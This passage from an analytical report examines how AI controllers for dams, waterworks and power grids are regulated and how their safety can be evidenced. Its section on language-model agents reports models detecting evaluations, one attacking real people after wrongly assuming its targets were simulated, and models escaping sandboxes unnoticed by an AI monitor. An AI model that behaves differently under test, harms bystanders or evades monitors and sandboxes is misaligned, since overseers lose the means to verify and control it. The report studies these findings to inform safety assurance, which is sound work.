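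| Decision to go ahead | Only if benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Same | An official signs to accept the risk |
| Review during use | At least yearly, with new tests | Same, plus monitoring for discrimination | Periodic, where feasible |
| Fail-safe | If nobody can intervene in time | Same | When practicable |
| Tests for disparities between groups | No | Yes | No |
| Consultation | No | Affected communities | A way to submit feedback, where appropriate |
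| Notice of an adverse decision | No | Yes | No |
| Human review or appeal | No | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Opt-out | No | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |

In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) are struck by how much of the 2024 memo survived the change of administration, including the rule that an agency must meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI. They also find that the new memo gives less priority to bias and equity. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo, so has some stake in its legacy, but the table mostly supports both points.

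Because of the merger, an agency that uses AI to control a dam must now consider appeals and public feedback, which the 2024 memo required only for rights-impacting AI. Neither helps much in an emergency. A farmer whose fields are flooded can appeal against the decision to open the gates, but too late to prevent the damage. Feedback could help more if the agency asked for it before the first flood season, but the agency can decide not to, because the requirement applies only "where appropriate".

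Some of the safety content is gone too. Vought's list of what an impact assessment must contain includes privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but not failure modes or the people most affected, and the water treatment example is no longer there. An agency still has to test the AI and prepare a plan to reduce its risks, so a competent engineer would study the failures anyway, but a less careful one could complete the assessment for a dam controller without writing down what happens if a gate sticks open.

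One change in the 2025 memo is an improvement, because it requires an official to sign for the remaining risk after seeing the independent reviewer's comments. The EU's AI Act doesn't specify who judges that this risk is acceptable. But the memo also tells agencies to let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to choose people who answer for the results of the work. At a hydropower plant, this could be the manager whose performance depends on how much electricity the plant produces.

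### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

Under both memos, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system. The officer must explain in writing why meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must tell OMB within 30 days, and must normally publish a summary.

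These safeguards are reasonable, but the officer who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, a conflict of interest like the Ministry of Defence's over the Nimrod. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, October 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in its AI directive, even the bans on certain uses.

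Avoiding the requirements without a waiver has become easier. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could decide that a system on OMB's list was not safety-impacting. The officer had to base the decision on a documented risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can make that decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the reasoning if it asks.

The exemption for pilots is new. The 2024 memo let agencies skip the minimum practices for testing only if the testing took place under controlled conditions. Now a pilot doesn't have to meet them if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in or out when possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The exemption makes sense for a chatbot that 200 volunteers try for a month. But suppose an agency lets AI set the gates at one dam for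 six months. The scale is limited to one dam, but a flood from it would be just as large as if the AI ran fifty, and people downstream could not opt out.

Both memos require agencies to stop using AI that doesn't comply. The first gave agencies until 1 December 2024, with possible extensions of up to a year, and the second gave them until April 2026. An agency can simply switch off a document-sorting tool, but a dam still has to release water after its AI is switched off, so the agency needs staff who can set the gates themselves. The 2025 memo requires a plan for discontinuing AI that performs badly, but doesn't mention keeping staff able to do the work without it.

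### What the dam and power agencies reported

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 as high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of these.

The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* lists no high-impact uses. The Bureau of Reclamation, which is part of Interior, directly operates 53 hydropower facilities, including Grand Coulee and Hoover, according to its *Hydropower Action Plan*. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company that runs dams and nuclear plants, has also identified no high-impact uses.

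These answers may well be correct, since American grid operators mostly use AI to forecast and advise. Reclamation's best-known project, for example, is a $680,000 contract with Upstream Tech for a pilot that predicts how much water will be available in western reservoirs (Yachnin, 2025, *Reclamation taps AI in bid to improve water forecasts*). The forecast doesn't control any gates, but if staff start to plan releases around it, somebody will have to decide when it has become a "principal basis" for their decisions, which is the test for high-impact AI.

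Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution calls this test "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Of the 555 uses presumed to be high-impact, agencies kept the label on 445 and decided that the other 110, about one in five, were not high-impact, often because of this test. Some agencies also removed the label from uses around the April deadline. The phrase "principal basis" was already in the 2024 definitions, but OMB's old list included AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which would have covered an influential forecast more easily.

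TVA describes high-impact uses as those that directly affect individual rights or public safety. This description leaves out critical infrastructure, which the memo lists separately. Staff who rely on it could overlook a controller whose failure would damage a transformer without hurting anyone.

The Department of Energy, which includes federal agencies that sell and transmit hydropower, has one of the four largest totals of high-impact uses. FedScoop's figures don't show whether any of these uses controls equipment. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) relies on staff to report their own high-impact uses with the help of a checklist. If the staff responsible for a system cannot meet the minimum practices, the chief AI officer decides between a waiver and possible termination. The department's AI board, which only has to meet once a year, is supposed to promote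 accreditation bodies that would develop "Nuclear Quality standards for AI". These standards are only an aim so far, but they would bring the department closer to the safety-case tradition.

One of the Energy Department's entries shows how little a reader can learn from an inventory. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI*, the department uses software from Dataminr to report incidents around its sites, including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration. The inventory describes the AI as replacing "a large team" but does not explain how the department manages the risks.

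The largest gap is probably at the Department of Defense, which doesn't have to report its uses of AI. Its Army Corps of Engineers produces more hydropower than Reclamation, and the exemption appears to cover the Corps's dams. The 2024 memo at least required yearly totals for AI uses that agencies left out of their inventories, including how many affected safety or rights, but the 2025 memo doesn't.

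Residents seem to have had little part in any of this. Schneier writes in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* that in practice federal agencies generally do not consult the public about their uses of AI, and that they apply the high-impact label inconsistently. People who live below a dam would have to find the inventory themselves, and from Interior's they would learn only that the department has identified no high-impact uses that would call for consulting them.

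### Korea lists water and energy alongside hiring

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers private companies as well as public bodies. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in certain areas. These areas include energy supply, drinking-water production, nuclear facilities and transport, along with hiring and loan decisions. The law's rights provisions cover infrastructure, unlike the EU's.

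The rights requirement is weak, however. A company that provides a product or service using high-impact AI must "endeavour" to assess its effects on basic rights beforehand, but faces no specific fine if it makes no effort. The main incentive is commercial, because public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed. This could matter in water and energy, where many buyers are public.

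The safety duties are firmer. Providers must have a plan for managing risks, arrange human supervision, protect users, explain the AI's results as far as is technically possible, and keep records of these measures. The science ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a violation. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, though the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year. A fine of that size would hardly affect K-water's decisions, given how much its AI saves at Hwaseong, but an order to suspend the system would.

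The AI that sets doses at Hwaseong works in one of the listed areas, and a wrong dose could make people ill, so it probably falls in the high-impact category. If so, the supervision duty would be the hardest for such a small staff to meet meaningfully.

### Britain relies on the regulators it already has

Britain has no general AI law. In a 2023 policy paper, the government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and a way to contest decisions. It left existing regulators to apply them within their own powers, and later asked some of those regulators to publish their plans.

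Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says workplace safety law already covers AI. It expects a risk assessment for any use that affects health and safety, with controls that reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An employer therefore has to treat a learned controller like any other source of danger, but usually doesn't have to show anyone the assessment before switching the controller on.

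Nuclear sites face stricter rules because they would have to include the controller in the safety case for the whole plant. In 2024, ONR published a joint paper on AI with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators. The three regulators advise developers to consider how much autonomy the AI has and what would happen if it failed. This is a sensible way to decide how much evidence to demand, and would work equally well for a waterworks.

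Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, comes closest to combining safety and rights. In its 2025 guidance on the ethical use of AI, it asks companies to consider fairness alongside safety, security and environmental effects, but the guidance creates no new obligations. Older rules may protect people better. Under Britain's emergency electricity code, planned cuts rotate between areas in three-hour periods, so a controller that followed the code could not keep cutting power to the same housing estate. Network companies also keep a register of customers who need extra help during a power cut, including people who depend on medical equipment. A company could check a controller's decisions against that register even without an AI law.

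In England, water companies must assess the risks at each treatment works and disinfect water before supplying it, and supplying water unfit for people to drink is a crime. These rules were written before anyone was likely to let a machine-learning model set the chemical dose. They give companies a strong reason to keep water safe, but they don't require companies to get the control system itself approved.

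Public bodies also have a duty under equality law. A city council that uses AI to time its pedestrian crossings must have "due regard" to the effect on disabled people, even if the software isn't labelled high-risk. The law doesn't prescribe a particular form of assessment, so residents may find out only by taking the council to court that it never did an assessment.

The British approach works best where the existing regulator is strong. Because the duties depend on the danger, it avoids disputes over whether a forecasting tool counts as a safety component. But no single regulator looks at both the safety and rights harms from the same controller, so a company could satisfy HSE without considering who loses electricity.

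### Safety cases for self-driving vehicles

Self-driving vehicles are the only area where governments have required a safety case in new rules made for AI. Since 2021, a UN regulation has covered systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The manufacturer must show an approval authority that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

A broader draft UN regulation would cover automated driving in general. A manufacturer would need a safety management system and a safety case. The authority would check both, test the vehicle and then receive reports on how the fleet performs. The draft combines the two approaches that British railways used one after the other. A UN working party agreed it in January 2026 and sent it to the forum that adopts vehicle rules, which was due to vote on it in June.

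Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, requires safety principles that will make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than average human driving, which includes driving drunk or while looking at a phone. It is also hard to measure, as the search for a human benchmark for trains has shown. Later regulations will set the details, and the government expects the company responsible for the vehicle to submit a safety case under them. The government planned to allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

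The Act also makes it a crime for that company to give false safety information or withhold relevant information. This partly addresses Leveson's concern about selective evidence, although an engineer who leaves out bad test results in good faith may not have committed a crime.

The Act also includes a limited rights assessment. Before permitting a self-driving taxi or bus service, the authority must consider whether doing so will improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers, and the operator must publish reports on what it does for them. These requirements address questions that crash statistics would miss, such as whether a wheelchair user can get into a taxi with no driver to help. They cover passengers but not the pedestrians who share the road with the vehicle.

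### Montana's law and the joint guidance

American states have mostly regulated AI that makes decisions about individuals. Montana is an exception. Its 2025 law mainly protects people's right to own and use computers, but it also requires operators to write a reasonable risk management policy if AI controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan prepared under federal requirements also meets this obligation.

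The law doesn't require this policy until after the operator deploys the system, so an operator could let AI run a substation before considering the risks. No regulator has to approve the policy, and the law doesn't mention effects on customers' rights. The requirement may still help investigators after an accident, because an operator without a policy would have broken the law.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published more detailed joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They advise operators to check whether they need AI, test it away from the live plant, keep people responsible for its decisions, and make sure the plant can carry on safely if the AI fails. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that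 the AI doesn't need permanent access to that network.

These recommendations would fit easily into a safety case, but they concentrate on security and physical safety and barely address who is harmed when a system decides correctly. The agencies say bluntly that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems. K-water would go against that advice if its work with OpenAI led to a language model choosing the chlorine dose. But the guidance is not binding, and South Korea was not among the countries that issued it.

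## What evidence could support a safety claim about a learned controller?

Governments often require operators to test AI before using it, but they seldom specify how much testing is enough. Showing that a controller fails as rarely as infrastructure requires can take thousands of years of testing, so most of the safety argument has to rely on other evidence.

### How much testing does a number need?

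Suppose a shutdown device fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is any occasion when it has to act. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 5% for 3,000 tests. If a device passes 3,000 tests in a row, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands.

Supporting a claimed failure rate of *p* generally takes about 3/*p* demands or hours without a failure. If the device fails once during the tests, the requirement rises to about 4.7/*p*, or 4,700 tests in this example.

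The stricter of the EU's two design targets for railway equipment is one failure in a billion operating hours. Showing that equipment meets it would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one unit running continuously. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the same requirement from an annex to IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems.

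Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give test records for a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. Testers find the common faults early, and the remaining ones rarely appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

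A learned controller can seem to build up a safety record quickly. One that sets a chemical dose every five minutes makes 3,000 decisions in less than 11 days. But if those days are dry, all 3,000 decisions are for water of much the same quality. A three-day flood adds 864 decisions but only one flood. To support a claim about floods, an operator should therefore count the floods the controller has handled rather than its decisions.

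Daniels and Tudor doubt that these statistics suit software at all. They imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. Defenders of the method reply that nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will arrive, so probability is still the right tool. IEC 61508 accepts this reasoning, but DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, does not. For a learned controller, it is safest to treat 3/*p* as a minimum, which is enough only if future conditions resemble the tests.

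### Why retraining weakens the record

According to Daniels and Tudor, engineers must restart the count of failure-free hours after any change to the software, unless they can justify keeping the earlier results. If an operator retrains a controller every month, each version runs for about 730 hours. A month without failures then supports only the claim that this version fails less than once every 243 hours, or about ten days.

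The operator could argue instead that the retraining process is reliable. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if we know only that a process has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten good versions, the chance that the eleventh is good is 11/12, or about 92%, which is far too low for a controller that sets chlorine doses.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) offers a way to apply existing evidence to a new version or environment, but the assessor must know something about how the old and new failure rates are related. Engineers who replace one valve know what has changed, whereas retraining can change every parameter in a model, and a version that is more accurate on average may be worse in floods. The operator can test every version on the same set of difficult cases, although developers who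 see those cases every month may start to tune the model to them.

A change of environment causes similar trouble, because software's reliability depends on the conditions in which people use it. Littlewood and Strigini know of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 because engineers had reused software from Ariane 4, which flew a different path. For a controller at a waterworks, a new farm upstream could be such a change.

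### Moving the claim to independent protection

Operators usually avoid these enormous numbers by adding independent protection. Suppose a dosing controller makes a dangerous demand on its protection once in ten years, and the protection, a separate limit on the pump, fails once in 1,000 demands. If the two fail independently, the accident rate is

0.1 a year × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year, or 1 in 10,000.

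An operator could realistically gather evidence for both numbers. For the controller, the operator needs about 30 failure-free plant-years, which 30 similar plants running the same version could provide in a year. For the pump limit, the operator needs 3,000 tests, which a technician could do on a test bench in a month at 100 a day. Showing the same accident rate from the plants' accident records alone would take 30,000 plant-years.

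As with the shared gas detector at the chlorine store, a common cause would undo this calculation. If 5% of the controller's failures also disable the protection, perhaps because both rely on the same flow meter, those failures alone cause accidents at a rate of

0.1 a year × 0.05 = 0.005 a year, or 1 in 200.

That is 50 times the original estimate, and making the pump limit a thousand times more reliable would hardly change it. To keep accidents from shared failures to 1 in 10,000 a year, no more than 0.1% of the controller's failures may also disable the protection. Engineers could not show this by testing, because they would have to observe about 3,000 controller failures, which would take 30,000 years at one every ten years. They have to remove shared causes by using separate sensors, power supplies and maintenance, and then look for any they have missed.

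The 5% is an illustration, and the true figure for a learned controller could be higher or lower. Research on ordinary software gives some reason for pessimism. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which several programs, written separately for the same task, failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis of the same data found that a majority vote among three programs was five to nine times as reliable as one program, a much smaller improvement than independent failures would have given.

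Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for every programmer to handle, so if one program fails on an input, a backup program is more likely to fail on it too. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software even when it has such backups. A second neural network trained on the same plant's records would probably also perform poorly in a flood that is missing from those records, but a mechanical stop works the same way in a flood as on any other day.

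### What the checks cannot catch

| Control function | Protection | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a power line | A power-flow calculation, which predicts the load on each line after the action | Switching that would overload a line | Wrong measurements, rapid instability, and a series of acceptable steps that ends badly |
| Setting a chlorine dose | A fixed limit on the pump | A dose above the pump's limit | Too little chlorine, or a permitted dose that is wrong for today's water |
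| Driving a train | A train-protection system that brakes if the train goes too fast or too far | Speeding and passing a red signal | A person on the track, or a signalling error that gives two trains the same section |

Even the simplest of these checks, a limit on the pump's output, has to change with the flow. If engineers set the limit so that chlorine cannot exceed 2 milligrams a litre at the plant's peak flow, the same pump output gives 8 milligrams a litre at night, when the flow is a quarter as high. Because the limit depends on the flow, a faulty flow meter could again cause both the controller and the check to fail. To detect and correct a dose that is too low, the operator also needs a separate chlorine sensor downstream and a standby pump.

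The power-flow calculation depends on knowing which breakers are open. If the control room's data show a line in service when it is not, the controller and the check will both use an incorrect model of the grid. A standard power-flow calculation also predicts only where the currents and voltages will settle, not whether the grid will reach that state smoothly or start to oscillate on the way.

The protection also needs a safe fallback for when it rejects a command. A train can usually stop, and a waterworks can often hold its last good dose for a while. A grid operator may have no such option, because if a line is already overloaded and the check rejects the controller's remedy, doing nothing leaves it overloaded.

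### A veto in a simulated grid

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a check of this kind. A neural network learned by trial and error to operate a small simulated grid. Before each action, a separate program simulated the next step and, if any line would exceed its limit, replaced the action with a safer one from a short list. Each run ended after 200 steps, or earlier if the grid collapsed.

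| Over 30 runs without extra faults | Average steps survived | Average peak line load |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 164.3 | 92% |
| Learned controller with the check | 187.6 | 89% |
| Random actions with the check | 102.1 | 96% |

The check helped. In another test, Malik disconnected a line during each run. The unchecked controller failed within 50 steps on average, while a version with both the check and longer-term planning lasted the full 200 steps across 20 runs.

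The results for random actions don't support Malik's claim that the safety of this design is independent of the learned controller's quality. The check screened every random action, yet the runs lasted only about half the possible time. Looking one step ahead can prevent the next overload but still allow a series of moves that leaves the grid with no good options. Even the learned controller with the check did not always finish its runs.

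Twenty successful runs are also very little evidence. By the 3/*p* rule, they show with 95% confidence only that the controller fails in fewer than about one run in seven. Both the grid and the check were simulations, so the experiment could not show what happens when a real grid differs from the model.

More thorough planning can keep a simulated power grid running much longer. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) compared controllers over up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks. Two standard learning methods kept the grid running for 1.1% and 20.7% of that time. A controller modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero, which searches through possible future moves, kept it running for an average of 7,486 steps, or about 93%. A controller with this record is still far from ready to work alone, although these figures don't predict real blackouts, because real grids also have human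 operators and protective relays.

*Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) notes that successful grid controllers often use simulation or search to choose an action. This makes it harder to check the action independently. If the controller picks an action because a power-flow model shows it to be safe, a check that uses the same model will nearly always pass it. An independent check would need a different model, and preferably different measurements.

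### Evidence about the controller itself

Even with protection in place, the accident rate still depends on how often the controller gives a dangerous command, so the controller needs to be studied too. The operator can start by defining an operating range, such as water between 2°C and 25°C with turbidity below a set level. Outside this range, the software switches to a simpler controller. But a combination of readings, such as very cold water with a summer level of algae, can be new even when each reading is normal.

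The operator then needs to know how much of the range the training data cover. If a controller has four inputs and engineers divide each into five bands, there are 625 combinations, and a few years of records could cover most of those that occur. With ten inputs there are nearly 9.8 million, and three years of readings at five-minute intervals would cover at most about 3% of them. Many of the rest will never occur in a real river, but somebody has to decide which. This is a good reason to use small models where they work well enough.

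Simulation can supply the missing conditions, including ones that would be too dangerous to create. Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* that researchers cannot experiment on working water networks, so they used a simulated one with five chlorine stations, 17 chlorine sensors and two flow meters. In each scenario, a small neural network set the chlorine doses every five minutes for three days. Some scenarios included contamination, which the controller could detect only through its usual readings.

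Because the water simulator was slow, the researchers trained another neural network to imitate it and developed the controllers on the imitation. They tested the best controllers on the simulator and used the results to improve the imitation. The final controllers performed better than one trained with a standard learning method. To support a safety claim, the operator would still have to show that the imitation matches the simulator and that the simulator matches the real pipes.

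The choice of training goals also affects the safety claim. Training rewarded low chlorine use, even concentrations, smooth dosing, and staying within chlorine limits. Because contamination was random, training did not directly reward a lower risk of infection, and the researchers measured that risk only afterwards. The method produces a range of controllers that trade these goals off differently, such as by using less chlorine or staying within the limits more reliably. Choosing among them is a safety decision, and the safety case should explain it.

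Silent running, like the shadow mode on the Stuttgart commuter network, tests the controller on live readings while human operators stay in charge. Engineers can see how the controller handles faulty sensors and unusual weather, and study each case where its outputs differ from the operators' decisions. But the readings all come from a plant that people are running well. If the controller were in charge, its small errors might push the water into a state that the operators would never have allowed, and silent running can't show how it would recover.

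Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of examples. For a small network, engineers may be able to prove that no combination of inputs within a stated range produces a dose above the limit, which no number of tests could show. But as Littlewood and Strigini warn, a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings. It doesn't cover a blocked pipe or a sensor wired to the wrong tank. Proofs are often more useful for the program that checks the controller, because that program can be much simpler than the controller itself.

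After the controller takes over, monitoring can show whether the assumptions still hold. For example, a rising number of rejected commands may mean that the river has changed. Salako and Muhammad (2026) argue in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the records need enough detail to be useful. Their example is a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only the total of four errors, an assessor can't tell how many were dangerous. Even a cautious analysis of such incomplete data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

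They also point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't prove that the car needed to brake. Likewise, when a check stops a grid command, engineers have to use the readings from just before the stop to work out what the command would have done, so the operator must keep those readings.

### What do current standards accept?

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in many industries, but its 2010 edition was written with conventional software in mind. It mentions AI mainly as a way to correct faults, and recommends against that use for all but the lowest of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses AI in safety functions more fully. One option it describes is to let AI control the equipment while a conventional system keeps the equipment safe. A technical report sets no requirements, so an operator can't claim to comply with it as they could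 with a standard.

Road vehicles have the most developed set of documents. Salako and Muhammad describe how they fit together:

- **ISO 26262** covers dangers from faulty electronics and software.
- **ISO 21448** covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that cannot recognise a pedestrian in low sun.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** adapts both to AI.
- **UL 4600** helps assessors examine the evidence for a self-driving system.

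ISO 21448, a standard for cars, deals with failures that occur without a fault in the usual sense, which are the failures that matter most for a learned controller. For example, a dosing model that sets the wrong dose in a flood may be doing what its training produced. Grids and waterworks have no comparable set of standards for AI. Their operators could borrow the structure of the car standards, but they would have to draw the hazards, limits and test conditions from their own industry.

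Under each of these documents, an operator needs more than a good test score. The documents call for an analysis of what could go wrong, evidence from development as well as testing, and monitoring in use. There is no agreed pass mark for a learned dosing controller, so the operator and the regulator have to agree on one, though the regulator may know much less about the model than the operator does.

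### Agents built on language models

The controllers above turn readings into a dose or a switching command. An agent built on a large language model can also read instructions, write programs and use other software, so engineers cannot easily list everything it might do. It can respond to signs that it is being tested.

The 3/*p* rule assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A regression model that sets a dose has no concept of a test, but some AI models do. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes findings from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

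Suppose an agent passes 3,000 simulated grid emergencies but suspects a test in 96% of them. If those runs are no evidence of how it would behave on a real grid, only the other 120 count. They support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 40, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the full set. This is the worst case, since the agent can suspect a test and still behave as it would on a real grid.

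It is hard to know how close the worst case is to the truth. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. An assessor would need to know this to correct the test results.

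A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. An agent that mistook a live substation for a training exercise could do great damage, and a more realistic test simulator would not prevent this mistake.

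Developers often use a second AI model to monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. In the weakest of its simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to limit what an agent can reach), the monitor saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

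That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. 凤凰网科技 also reports that this was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. So monitoring is still useful, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of its foundations are weakening faster than they expected.

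An operator should therefore be careful about counting an AI monitor as independent protection. Two language models may misread the same situation, especially if they come from the same company. An agent may also try to bypass a limit, which an ordinary dosing model never does. A maximum dose set in software offers little protection if the agent has permission to change that software. A mechanical stop that only a technician can adjust is much stronger.

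*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) argues that an agent's trustworthiness depends on the requirements of the system it works in, such as timing and the consequences of a wrong action. A safety claim needs much less evidence if the agent drafts switching plans for a separate program and a human engineer to check than if the same agent controls the breakers directly.

### Can general-purpose models have a real safety case?

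AI companies and government researchers have begun to write safety cases for general-purpose models. In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether these cases meet the standard engineers expect in older industries.

Feakins and colleagues think many proposed safety cases for AI focus too narrowly on whether a finished model is safe to release. In aviation, an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the final tests are only one part of the evidence. A comparable case for an AI model would cover the choice of training data and methods, and would continue until the company withdrew the model from use. Feakins and colleagues also object to making a separate case for each stage, because a decision at one stage can create a danger at another.

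Their other main criticism is about which harms count. One influential proposal, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, defines a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A dosing agent that killed 50 people would not meet that definition. A waterworks could therefore buy a model with an excellent safety case that doesn't address the kind of accident its operators fear.

Lee and colleagues attribute more of the difficulty to the technology. Traditional safety cases depend on engineers knowing what they are building and on its behaviour staying fixed after approval. Developers of general-purpose models discover many abilities only after training, and often have no agreed correct answer to test against. The operator may also have no control over an outside supplier's updates to the model. Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates and a safety case that changes as new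 test results arrive. But their worked example is a system that evaluates government tenders, so it doesn't show whether the templates would work for an AI that controls a breaker or a pump.

The two sides partly agree. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the older quantitative methods will work poorly on such models, and Lee and colleagues accept that traditional safety cases already deal with uncertain risks and human operators. They differ mainly over whether unpredictable abilities call for new kinds of argument or for earlier and more thorough use of the traditional approach.

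The older approach is easier to follow for infrastructure than for a general-purpose model. The operators of the waterworks already know that the dangers are too much chlorine, too little chlorine, and a loss of supply. They can write a conventional safety case for the plant that treats the agent as a component that might issue any command it has access to, and show that the pump limit and the downstream sensor would still keep the water safe. This is harder for a power grid, where dangerous commands are often normal on their own.

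The objection about updates is harder to answer. A supplier that changes its model every few weeks restarts the operator's test record each time, perhaps without telling the operator. The operator could require the supplier to keep the same version running and give notice of changes, but a small waterworks has little bargaining power over a large AI company.

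## When would the two methods reach different verdicts?

Even a controller that never fails has to decide who loses power when electricity runs short. Suppose this happens in a city of one million people during a cold week, and an AI system chooses which districts to disconnect. It finds two plans that would keep the grid stable. Plan A rotates the cuts so that everyone spends 10 hours without power. Plan B disconnects the same 200,000 people for 50 hours each and keeps the other 800,000 connected. Both plans add up to 10 million person-hours without power.

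### Four tests of the same two plans

Assume that each hour without power gives an average resident a 1 in 2 million chance of dying. Both plans then lead to five expected deaths, so their calculated total risk is the same. If Plan B needs less switching, its calculated total risk will be slightly lower.

The tie depends on the fiftieth hour of an outage being as dangerous as the first. Houses take time to cool, so the later hours are probably more dangerous. If the danger grew with the square of an outage's length, Plan B would do five times as much harm. But if most accidents happened in the first minutes, when lifts stop and traffic lights go out, Plan B would be safer because it disconnects a fifth as many people.

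A limit on individual risk can give a different answer, depending on how often shortages happen. One shortage gives each resident a 1 in 200,000 chance of dying under Plan A, and each disconnected resident a 1 in 40,000 chance under Plan B. Both are below the British limit for the public of 1 in 10,000 a year. If Plan B disconnects the same districts in five shortages in one winter, the risk to their residents reaches 1 in 8,000, which exceeds the limit. The operator could fix this by disconnecting a different 200,000 people each time. The ALARP test might not require that, since moving a risk from one district to another doesn't reduce it.

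In an equality review, assessors check whether the cuts fall more heavily on people who share a protected characteristic, such as a disability or an ethnic background. If the 200,000 are a cross-section of the city, the assessors will have no objection to Plan B, even though it is obviously unequal. Equality law mostly compares groups, and the people affected have only where they live in common.

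Under the proportionality test, both plans serve a legitimate aim and achieve it. The next step is to look for a less restrictive alternative. That is Plan A for the 200,000 and Plan B for everyone else, so the result depends on the final weighing, which is about whether it is excessive to impose 40 extra hours on each of 200,000 people to spare each of 800,000 people ten. Both sides come to 8 million person-hours, but a court would probably think 50 hours in freezing weather far worse than 10, and expect the operator to justify Plan B. A technical reason might be enough, for instance that only these districts have remotely controlled switches, although the court could then ask why the operator hadn't fitted more.

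### Adding people on home medical equipment

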